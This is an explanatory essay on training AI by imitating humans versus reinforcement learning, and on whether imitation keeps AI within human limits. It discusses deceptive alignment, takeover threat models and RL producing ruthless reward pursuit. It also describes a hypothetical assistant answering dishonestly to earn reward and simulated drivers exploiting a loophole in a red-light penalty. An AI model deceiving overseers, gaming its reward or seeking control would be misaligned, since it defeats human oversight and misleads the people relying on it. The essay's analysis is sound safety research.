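# Imitating human answers and learning to act like humans: extrapolation, simulation and honesty in AI training

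## Two ways of training on human behaviour

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to do what people did in recorded cases. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Most current language models, the programs behind chat assistants, are trained with both. The choice of method affects what a system does in situations its training did not cover, and whether it reports what it has worked out or what a person would have said in its place.

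Imitation is more common than the name suggests. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognisers copy the people who labelled the pictures, and that translation systems copy human translators. The exceptions Christiano listed were RL and game-playing programs, which work towards a score that somebody has defined.

Suppose a parcel company wants an assistant that answers yes or no when a customer asks whether a parcel is on the depot shelf. The company could collect several years of such questions, along with what the clerks had on their screens at the time, and train a model to write what the clerks wrote. Or it could build a simulated depot with aisles, shelves and parcels, and have the assistant search it and report. The simulator stores the true position of every parcel, so a program can check each report.

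Either way, training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it says or does. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical settings. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

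### Learning from the clerks' records

The company's training data consists of pairs, each holding a situation and the answer a clerk gave in it. Output imitation adjusts the policy so that those answers become as probable as possible. A product of thousands of small probabilities is awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms and maximise a sum:

Σ ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ), over all recorded pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ).

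This is the likelihood objective. Supervised learning on fixed pairs of this kind is called behavioural cloning. When the learner is an existing language model and the pairs are selected example answers, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Suppose the screen showed exactly the same thing in ten records, and the clerks wrote "yes" in nine of them and "no" in one. A policy that gives each answer probability 0.5 scores 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93. A policy that says "yes" with probability 0.9 scores −3.25. Raising that probability to 0.99 lowers the score to −4.70, because the single "no" now has probability 0.01, and the logarithm of 0.01 is large and negative. The score is highest at exactly 0.9, the frequency with which the clerks wrote "yes".

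So the objective is to match what the clerks wrote, including their mistakes. Nothing in the sum refers to the shelf, so the parcel's real position matters only as far as it influenced the clerks.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

If P is the clerks' distribution (0.9 yes, 0.1 no) and Q is the even-handed policy (0.5 each), the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. This matches the earlier result, where the even-handed policy scored 3.68 below the best one over ten records, or about 0.37 per record. More generally, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT objective has the same solutions as minimising the KL divergence from the expert's distribution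 to the model's.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the policy first and the clerks second, the same two distributions give 0.51. The difference is larger for a policy that always says "yes". With the clerks first, its divergence is infinite, because the clerks sometimes write "no" and the policy never does. With the policy first, it is only 0.11. Imitation by maximum likelihood puts the people first, so it heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything they do. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that when experts do a task in two distinct ways and the model is too simple to represent both, matching with the people first averages over the two, while matching with the policy first settles on one.

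### Learning from a score

RL replaces the records with a reward, a number that says how well an attempt went. The aim is to maximise expected reward,

J(π) = E[Σ rₜ | π],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the average runs over attempts that the policy itself makes. In the depot the reward could be 1 when the report matches the simulator's record and 0 when it does not.

Suppose the assistant can see only the screen, and that in cases like this one the parcel is on the shelf nine times in ten. Saying "yes" with probability p gives an average reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Copying the clerks' frequency, p = 0.9, gives 0.82, while always saying "yes" gives 0.90, so training on the reward pushes the policy towards always saying "yes". Now suppose the assistant can also walk to the shelf. If some of its early attempts include looking before answering, those attempts score better, and training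 makes looking more frequent, even if no clerk ever looked.

In REINFORCE, one of the basic RL algorithms, the learner samples answers from its current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Behavioural cloning also raises the log-probability of answers, but the answers come from an expert and are not weighted by a score. For language models, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the RL objective as the average reward over the model's own responses and the cloning objective as the average log-probability of an expert's responses.

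According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), however, trial and error usually takes thousands or millions of steps in the environment, whereas demonstrations show the learner directly what to do. But an imitator generally does not aim to outperform its expert. Rewards are also limited, since they cover only what the scorer can check.

### What to match, and how to learn it

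Training a system on human behaviour involves two separate choices, which people often combine when they contrast "imitating answers" with "acting in a simulation". The first is whether the system should match a written answer or a whole course of decisions. The second is whether it learns to do so from fixed records or by acting and seeing what follows. All four combinations exist, and the depot examples below illustrate them.

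| What to match | From fixed records | By acting and seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| A written answer | Train on the clerks' past replies | Generate replies, and favour those that are hard to tell from a clerk's |
| A course of decisions | Train on logs of clerks searching the depot | Search the simulated depot, and favour searches that resemble a clerk's |

Fixed records can teach a sequence of decisions. ALVINN, a driving system from 1988, learned to steer from camera images paired with human steering angles. More recently, *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates software through its screen. Each SFT example is a single step from a longer interaction and contains the instruction, the recent history, the current screen and the response to reproduce. The agent learns a sequence of actions from these examples before any RL begins.

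The right-hand column is less familiar. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis survey, a second network (the discriminator) learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent acts in the environment and receives a higher reward the more the discriminator mistakes its actions for the expert's. This is RL, but the reward depends on resemblance to human behaviour, with no score for doing the task well. Zeng and colleagues describe SPIN, a related method for written answers, in which a model trains against its own earlier outputs to bring its answers closer to the demonstrations.

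An agent in a simulation can learn by imitation, by task reward, or by both in turn. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used both to train an agent for three-dimensional video games. The agent sees the screen and presses keys as a player would, without access to the game's internal state. Most of its training data by volume came from recorded human play. A reinforcement learning stage then rewarded it for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the game world. Without this training, two versions of Gemini, the underlying general language model, succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks.

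One of the SIMA Team's examples resembles the depot example. A user asked the agent to inspect some egg-shaped objects and say what they were made of. The agent went over to one, read the text that appeared on screen, and reported that they were plants containing carbon.

The methods in both columns face distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. The clerks' records may come from ordinary weeks, but in December parcels pile up on the floor. Osa and colleagues note that collecting demonstrations for every situation usually costs too much, so the learner ends up in states the expert never visited. A policy that acts can also cause the shift itself, because one wrong turn leads to an aisle that no clerk's log includes, and errors can then compound. An agent that practises in the simulator sees the results of its own wrong turns, but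 only in the simulator, and the real depot may have worse lighting and torn labels.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it states what the system itself considers most probable, whether or not that is true. In everyday speech, honest answers are usually also truthful, but the depot example shows how an answer can be one without the other.

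Suppose the assistant goes to the shelf, finds a box with the right label, concludes that the parcel is there, and answers "yes". But someone had stuck the label on the wrong box and the parcel had left on the morning van, so the answer is false, though honest.

On another day the assistant looks and finds an empty space, and all its evidence suggests the parcel is gone. It answers "yes" anyway, because clerks nearly always wrote "yes" for parcels of this kind. The parcel has in fact slipped behind a larger box on the same shelf, so the answer is true but dishonest. A checker that compares reports with the parcel's real position would mark this answer right and an honest "no" wrong.

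*Truthful AI* (2021) makes the same distinction, treating honesty as agreement between a system's statements and its beliefs, and truthfulness as agreement between its statements and the world. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often read tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model that merely knows more look more honest. Their measurements suggest that this confusion matters, because across 27 language models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest under pressure to lie.

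In a simulated depot, truth is easier to check than honesty because the program can look up the parcel. Checking honesty requires some way of finding out what the system considered likely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that researchers sometimes lack this insight into a model, and that honesty then has no working definition for that model.

### How language models combine the two

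Language model training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). The objective is the same sum of log-probabilities as before, applied to whatever people happened to write. SFT then applies the same objective to chosen answers. People often write these answers, but Zeng and colleagues note that a strong existing model sometimes writes them, in which case the new model is imitating another model.

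RL comes after SFT. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the policy is trained to produce answers that score well on this prediction, so the reward is still an estimate of human judgement. Other rewards come from checking the result, such as whether a program runs correctly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on an open NVIDIA model, describes an RL stage after SFT that uses checkable rewards across many environments at once, including computer terminals, office work, software engineering, search and chat.

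*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) finds the same order, cloning and then RL, across language, vision and robotics. This order is practical because demonstrations greatly reduce the learner's blind exploration, and the reward lets it find better answers than any in the demonstrations.

The second stage usually preserves some of what the model learned in the first. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, which is a constant β times the KL divergence from the new policy to a reference model, usually the one SFT produced. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution for the best policy, in which each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

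Suppose SFT has left the depot assistant answering "yes" with probability 0.9. The parcel is gone, and the checker gives a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". With β = 1, the best policy under the penalty still answers "no" only 23% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 94% of the time. The checker's rewards are the same in both cases, so how far they outweigh the clerks' habit depends on β, which the developer chooses.

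## Whether an imitator keeps human limits

A penalty that keeps the depot assistant close to the clerks' habits is a drawback when those habits produce a wrong "yes", but it may also be a safeguard. Clerks get some parcels wrong, but no clerk would lock the other staff out of the building to keep the error count down, and an assistant that really copies clerks shouldn't either. If copying people rules out everything people would never do, imitation solves a large part of the AI safety problem, though it presumably also rules out discoveries people have never made.

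### The copycat argument

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The case for its safety has three premises:

1. In every situation, the agent does what it predicts its user would do there.
2. Its predictions are accurate.
3. The user would not do anything catastrophic in any of those situations.

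If all three hold, the agent will not do anything catastrophic. Christiano thought this more sensible than it first appears, because it rules out most disasters without anyone having to list them. For example, the agent won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

Premise 1 needs interpreting, since a person is never literally in a robot's situation. Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that person and machine produce the same kind of output. Where people are bad at the task (few could steer a robot arm joint by joint), the agent can copy a person helped by a simpler AI that handles the basic movements.

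Some participants in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, criticized premise 3 because they worried that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The proposal was to run very many imitations, each thinking much faster than a person. No human has been in that position, so there is no record of how people behave in it.

Christiano himself objects to premise 2. Machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, so they cannot imitate people exactly in any rich domain. The system's behavior then depends on how it approximates human behavior.

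### The robot that always fails

Christiano's example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds on 95% of trials, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can fail too, and its failures look just like the person's.

Let q be the probability that the robot fails, so that it stacks slowly with probability 1 − q. Its owner would like q to be small. With the robot first, the KL divergence is

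D(robot‖human) = (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/0] + q ln[q/0.05].

The zero is there because the person never stacks slowly, and it makes the first term infinite for every q below 1. Only the robot that never stacks anything (q = 1) has a finite score. The first term is then zero, which leaves ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural).

Maximum likelihood uses the other direction, with the person first. Here the divergence is infinite whatever q is, because the person usually stacks fast and the robot never can. A neural network, however, gives every outcome at least a sliver of probability. If the robot's model puts 0.001 on a fast stack, the divergence becomes

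0.95 ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 ln(0.05/q).

The first term is 6.51 for every q, and the second falls as q rises, so the best imitator fails as often as it can. Each failure matches something in the data, but a slow stack doesn't, because the person never produced one.

Total variation distance behaves differently. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which for any q of at least 0.05 comes to

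½[0.95 + (1 − q) + (q − 0.05)] = 0.95.

Under total variation, the q cancels, so a robot that always fails is exactly as good an imitator as one that fails 5% of the time. Christiano claims only that "many natural definitions" of the best imitation favour failure. Total variation is an exception, since it favours neither failure nor the useful robot.

| Measure | Robot that always fails | Robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time |
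|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person on a trial | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence, robot first | 3.0 | infinite |
| KL divergence, person first, with 0.001 on a fast stack | 6.36 | 6.51 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence, robot first, counting only whether the pile stands | 3.0 | 0 |

Training against a discriminator doesn't help. If the discriminator learns from a logarithmic score, the robot ends up minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is lower for a robot that always fails (0.59 nats) than for the useful one (0.66 nats).

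The last row of the table shows one solution. If the comparison covers only whether the pile stands, the slow robot is a perfect imitator. But then somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that requires a view about what the person was trying to do. Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation. The system could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or a rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Either method produces a robot that stacks blocks, but the robot still does something its user wouldn't do, since the user never stacks slowly.

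Michael Cohen, a computer scientist who defended imitation in *Just Imitate Humans?*, replied that an imitator with enough data will learn everything a human can do that it is able to learn. Cohen added that wanting it simply to get the task done is just wishing for a safe general AI. The reply seems right for single tokens. A language model can produce any word a person can type, so it has no equivalent of the missing fast stack. For whole answers, I think the reply works only where the model can also reproduce the thinking behind the answer. A model that cannot follow an expert's calculation may still copy the expert's confident tone, which would be another form of the robot's failure.

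### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim than the copycat argument. They concede that some kinds of AI may threaten human survival, but argue that an advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate people probably would not. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, so an advanced imitator very likely wouldn't do both.

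This argument survives the block-stacking case better than the copycat argument does. The clumsy robot is a bad imitator, but its failures are human failures, and nothing about them tends towards conquest. The argument is weaker where it moves from "imitates well" to "never does this one thing". Maximum likelihood penalises a model far less for adding to human behaviour than for leaving parts of it out. Suppose a policy matches people perfectly except in one decision in a million, when it does something no person would do. Its KL divergence, with the human distribution as the first argument, is about a millionth of a nat per decision, which is easily lost among the ordinary errors of a real model. Over ten million decisions, the policy would still perform that act about ten times.

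But a takeover would require a long series of slips that all served one plan, so a critic has to explain where the plan would come from. In most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut, it is supposed to come from some part of the imitator that has its own aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that very good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. He argued that the component that makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and that controlling the world's resources makes most goals easier to reach. Cohen and Hutter answer that this component would need a model of what its actions do. They argue that in the simplest model that fits its experience, its actions affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. A model in which its actions also affect the outside world through the computer's hardware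 is more complex, and nothing the component has observed supports it.

The reply is convincing for a system that predicts fixed records, because the records stay the same whatever it computes. It is less convincing for an agent whose outputs change what it sees next. That agent has plenty of evidence that its choices affect the world, and a model limited to the computation itself would no longer explain what the agent observes.

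David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2019 that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X the way a person would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore pick up superhuman planning from human examples. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data. People don't seize the world's resources to make sure a report gets finished, so the data contradict the hypothesis that they plan optimally.

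Some arithmetic shows how strong this reply is. If the optimal planner is 100 bits simpler to describe than the human one, it starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favor. If recorded decisions are on average half as probable under optimal planning as under human planning, 100 of them bring the odds to even, and language models train on trillions of tokens.

Krueger called an earlier version of this reply "a very good argument" in *Just Imitate Humans?*, but pointed out that neural networks are not ideal Bayesian reasoners. They may learn in bursts, first learning to plan in general and only later learning the restrictions that make planning human, and they would be dangerous in between. This seems a minor worry for behavioural cloning, since a half-trained network that only predicts old records cannot act on its plans. It matters more if the network acts in the world while it is still learning,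 or if training ends before it has learned the human restrictions for rare situations.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described **deceptive alignment**, in which a trained system might contain an agent that behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern RL. They argue that in an imitator, the hidden agent would have to believe that it persists from one training step to the next, and that predicting human actions does not require that belief.

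They also argue that the agent could not protect itself. Some part of the network must compute what a person would do, and during training the agent only has to approve the result, which they say requires no intelligence. Training would therefore repurpose the agent's share of the network for something more useful.

This second argument is strongest when the agent and the human-predicting part are separate. If the same machinery simulates human planning and does the agent's own planning, removing it would make the predictions worse, so training would tend to keep it. The argument also assumes that training tends to remove idle parts, which depends on the training method and on how much spare capacity the network has.

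The replies make a strong case that imitation of fixed records gives a system little reason to develop aims of its own. They don't cover a system that is later trained with RL, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim that they do. Another participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the concern that a dangerous RL agent could be built before a safe imitator, because the agent may need only a rough model of people while the imitator needs an accurate one. Cohen answered that an agent capable of taking over the world would also have to model people's strategic thinking closely.

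### Where a language model's abilities come from

Gwern Branwen, an essayist, imagined a model that takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and acts the story out. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe such a character winning but cannot write a plan that would work in reality, so a system that imitates the author can't either. In this argument, the imitator is harmless because it is no cleverer than people, so the argument fails if its abilities exceed theirs.

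It therefore matters how much of language models' ability comes from imitation rather than RL. In July 2026 one AI safety researcher argued that most of what the models can do still comes from imitation, even though developers devote a lot of training compute (about 20%, by one guess) to RL with checkable rewards.

The argument starts from how much a model can learn per unit of computation. In imitation, the model learns from every token. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Suppose an RL attempt and a human text are each 10,000 tokens long, and each token of the text carries one bit of new information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The text then provides 10,000 bits, while the result of the RL attempt provides at most one, or 0.01% as much. The July argument includes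 a similar estimate that RL might contribute only 0.01% of the information even if it took half of the compute.

To illustrate the same point with made-up success rates, suppose a program that writes random tokens completes a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitation raises the probability to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. If each doubling counts as one bit of selection, imitation contributes log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 bits, and RL contributes log₂(900), or about 10 bits.

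The models' written reasoning also suggests that RL isn't the main influence on them. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so nothing in RL keeps the steps before it readable, and a model shaped mainly by RL should drift towards gibberish. The models' reasoning can be odd, but it is still recognisably language. Experiments on open models in 2025 supported the same conclusion, because models without this kind of RL could generally solve the same problems given a thousand or so attempts. However, another team reported tasks where extra attempts didn't help.

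Critics of the July argument doubted that bits measure what matters for safety. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes bits but has no bearing on safety. Goals and habits of reasoning may take very few, and one critic noted that a complete RL training program fits in about 500 lines of code. A few bits from RL could therefore determine what a model does with everything it learned from people. The July author largely accepted this, but replied that imitation also supplies goals. A model trained only on human text will continue "I'm cold" with putting on a coat, and once the model has tools, such a continuation becomes an action.

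Another critic asked why companies would use a fifth of their compute on RL if it is so inefficient. One answer was that RL is better targeted. If only one in a thousand of the bits in human text helps with tasks that customers pay for, this targeting makes up for a factor of a thousand in efficiency. Imitation also has diminishing returns, so a company that has already used most of the good text gains more from additional RL than from more imitation.

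The bit count also depends on the length of the task. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves it with probability 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively never. If RL raises the per-step rate to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time, and RL has contributed about 65 bits without teaching any new kind of step. A longer task also lowers the random program's chances, so imitation may still account for most of the total. But a model could reach a conclusion that no person has reached just by becoming more reliable at human-style steps.

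So the July argument is persuasive about where the models' knowledge comes from, but much less so about what governs their choices, which is what the copycat argument depends on. The July author drew from this the worrying conclusion that RL tends to produce ruthless pursuit of the reward, and that the more RL a model receives, the more RL dilutes the human character the model got from imitation.

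### Whether learning itself can be imitated

Over months and years, people also learn to do things that nobody could do before. In March 2026 the same researcher argued that an imitator cannot copy this learning process, however well it copies the results.

The central example is a deep Q network, an RL program that learns to play Atari games by repeatedly adjusting its estimates of how good each move is. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, learns to predict the program's moves from a recording of a million steps, during which the program goes from random play to skilled play. The transformer's weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) are then frozen. It may play as well as the program did at the end of the recording. According to the March argument, the transformer would not improve over the next ten million moves, although the original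 program would.

The learning program improves by changing its weights, with each change building on the last. The frozen transformer can use only temporary values computed from the text or moves in its input. For each new token, it passes these values through a fixed number of layers, which allows too few sequential operations to reproduce millions of successive updates. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could find the learning program among all possible programs and keep running it, but training a real transformer selects from a much narrower set.

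Suppose someone spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. On this account, a language model can imitate the person before and after that month, but it can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has invented yet. The March argument predicts, though nobody has tested this, that a model trained on text from before linear algebra existed would be unable to extend the field, even with many linear algebra textbooks in its context window (the text it can consult while answering). Each sentence in those books relies on concepts that the model would have to work out again for every token.

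Several researchers replied that the limit on successive steps applies to a single token. A model that writes its reasoning down can read it back, so a conclusion reached in a late layer becomes an input to the early ones. The March author answered that such notes are just more textbook material, and that a person who had never studied the subject couldn't use them either. One critic agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought RL might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to notice when one had failed.

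Others objected that the argument is about transformers more than about imitation. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, could in principle keep learning with fixed weights. One respondent trained a small one on runs of 50 steps to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines, and it continued to learn up to step 100. This is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim, but a modest one, because the rule only requires keeping track of averages and counts.

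Developers can also save a model's successful work and retrain on it. The March author accepts that some such system might learn continually, but would credit the retraining program rather than imitation. The system needs some way to select which new ideas to keep. If it selects them by testing results, each round of retraining moves the model further from the people it first copied, and the argument that imitation makes it safe applies to less and less of what it does.

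### Proofs that no person had written

Both arguments came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred AI proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is intractable. Nobody had written this proof before, so the AI could not have copied it.

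The models also did more than repeat what experts believed. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if given access to the right classical look-up function. One of the October papers proves that it could. Aaronson writes that most researchers had expected the opposite, so a system that imitated the experts' answers would have got this wrong.

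These systems were trained with more than imitation. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they trained their 2025 mathematical olympiad model with reinforcement learning and gave it hours to think about a problem. The results don't refute Cohen and Hutter, whose claim is about imitation alone, but they show that a system that starts from human text can go well beyond what any human has worked out. The reassurance that nobody could write a plan that works therefore doesn't apply to models trained this way.

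The AI still relied largely on human ideas. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. This fits the July account well, because people supplied the concepts and the AI used them to complete a proof that had been too long and complicated for the few people who tried.

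In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, working with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he says, and supplied key steps that he has not yet mastered. In comments summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Because an expert guided Claude for several months, it is hard to tell how much of the route to the proof was Claude's. There is less doubt about OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

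The Unique Games proof is harder to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine existing concepts. It depends on an error-correcting code, which stores information with enough redundancy to expose mistakes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof uses a completely new code, built recursively, and neither of the two familiar in the field. In March, supporters of the view that models cannot learn continually could still point out that AI had produced no useful new concepts in mathematics, but that has been difficult to maintain since October.

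Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), a Chinese report on the race to prove the conjecture, says that Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT had posted a proof of a related but weaker result three weeks earlier, also using a new error-correcting code. The AI's code was thus of a kind that specialists were already looking for, even if they had not thought of this one.

The July author had also compared reading an AI proof to learning a stranger's name, because the fact is new but an expert can quickly fit it into what they already know. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from an AI. Bad writing explains some of the difficulty, since she also complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained appeals to earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Chaim Goodman-Strauss making a similar complaint, that a paper about three-dimensional tiles has novel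 ideas but is needlessly hard to follow. Until mathematicians have rewritten these proofs, it will be hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from alien concepts and how much from poor exposition.

None of this tests the March argument directly, because each proof began from mathematics already in the training data and none required a model to found a new field and then build on it for years. Proving the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", would come closer to such a test. Witten told Mint that this half has no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and guessed that a proof is "pretty far off".

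## Training agents to act like people in simulation

The July author worries that RL dilutes what a model learned from people. This is hard to measure in a language model but easier in driving, where simulators store the position of every car, large collections of recorded human driving are public, and researchers have trained simulated drivers by imitation, by reward alone, and by reward combined with a human anchor. A human anchor is a model fitted to human data, which developers use to penalise a learning agent for departing from human choices.

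### Imitating recorded trajectories

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) models traffic much as a language model models text. It cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces, groups similar pieces, and keeps one representative of each group as a "motion token". A slow left bend might be one token and a gentle stop another. It also cuts the map into road tokens of at most five metres. A transformer takes the nearby road and the recent motion of surrounding vehicles as input, and assigns a probability to every possible next motion token.

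The model is trained with the same objective the parcel company used on its clerks, here applied to the recorded driver's next token. To simulate traffic, the model draws a token for every road user, moves them all forward by half a second, and repeats. Small errors can compound when a model builds on its own output, so during training Wu and colleagues sometimes replace the correct token with a near neighbour and continue from the displaced position.

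The method took first place on a public leaderboard for simulated road users, run by the self-driving car company Waymo. But its objective penalizes a token that leads to a crash no more than any other token the recorded driver didn't choose. The method also needs a lot of human driving data, which is expensive to collect.

### Reward alone, among copies

Self-play is RL in which the other agents in the environment are copies of the learner. It needs no recorded driving, and a single graphics card can simulate hundreds of thousands of steps a second.

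For games with two players and one winner, theory supports self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does. A chess program therefore doesn't need to know how people play, but a driver needs to know how other people drive, because two drivers who meet both want to avoid a crash and there are several ways to do so.

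Suppose two cars driven by copies of the same agent meet on a narrow road. Each keeps to its own left or its own right, and both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. If the copies currently keep right with probability p, the average reward is p for keeping right and 1 − p for keeping left. Training therefore reinforces whichever choice is already more common until all the copies agree, so the side they settle on depends on the initial value of p.

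The copies get a perfect score whether they all keep left or all keep right. But if they settled on the left and one of them then meets people who keep right 98% of the time, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.02. More training among copies wouldn't help, because they already get the maximum reward with each other.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no reward for giving way when joining a main road from a side road. It then tested them in 63 encounters in which a car on the main road and a car on the side road would collide if neither changed speed. None collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Pulling out of a side road is safe for such a driver as long as a copy of the same driver controls the approaching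 car.

### Nine reward terms

One remedy is to write the conventions into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained one small network to control every road user in a simulator, GIGAFLOW, over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. Their reward has nine terms. Agents gain reward by reaching waypoints, keeping to their lane and its direction, and moving forward. They lose reward by colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and taking longer than necessary.

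The team drew most of the weights on these terms at random for each agent. The basic weight on a collision, for example, could be anything from 0 to 3. Each agent observed only its own weights, and it shared the road with cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights, and a few who drove against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents were occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard at arbitrary moments. This variety makes it risky to depend on a private convention, because many of the copies won't follow it.

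In simulated traffic made up of cautious copies of itself, the resulting policy drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents. It collided in 0.43% of about 44,000 scenes built from Waymo's recordings, in which simple rules controlled the other cars. A driver trained by behavioural cloning collided in 4.59%.

GIGAFLOW used no human driving data, but its reward contains much of what a driving instructor teaches. The team had to know those conventions, write them as formulas and choose sensible ranges for the weights. Some choices were delicate, such as keeping red lights in training to ten seconds or less, because an agent that discounts later rewards may otherwise drive through them.

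Sisask and colleagues used much of this method, but their penalty for running red lights had a loophole. It applied when a car crossed the stop line, which spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. As far as they could tell, GIGAFLOW's lights worked in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, which may or may not explain the difference.

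### Reward with a human anchor

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced most of those hand-written terms with a small sample of human driving. Their reward is +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Such a reward would also suit an agent that reached its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Training has three steps:

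1. **Recover the human actions.** The recordings are nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The researchers use only the path of the Waymo car itself, which an expert was driving by hand. From each pair of positions a tenth of a second apart, they work out how far the car moved forward and sideways and how much it turned, then round this to the nearest action the simulator allows. Two hundred scenes give 30 minutes of driving.
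2. **Clone the driver.** A network τ learns by behavioural cloning to predict the human action from what the car could observe. The researchers then freeze it. This is the anchor.
3. **Train by self-play.** A new policy π starts from random settings and controls every road user in the scene. It practises for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

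In the third step, training minimises

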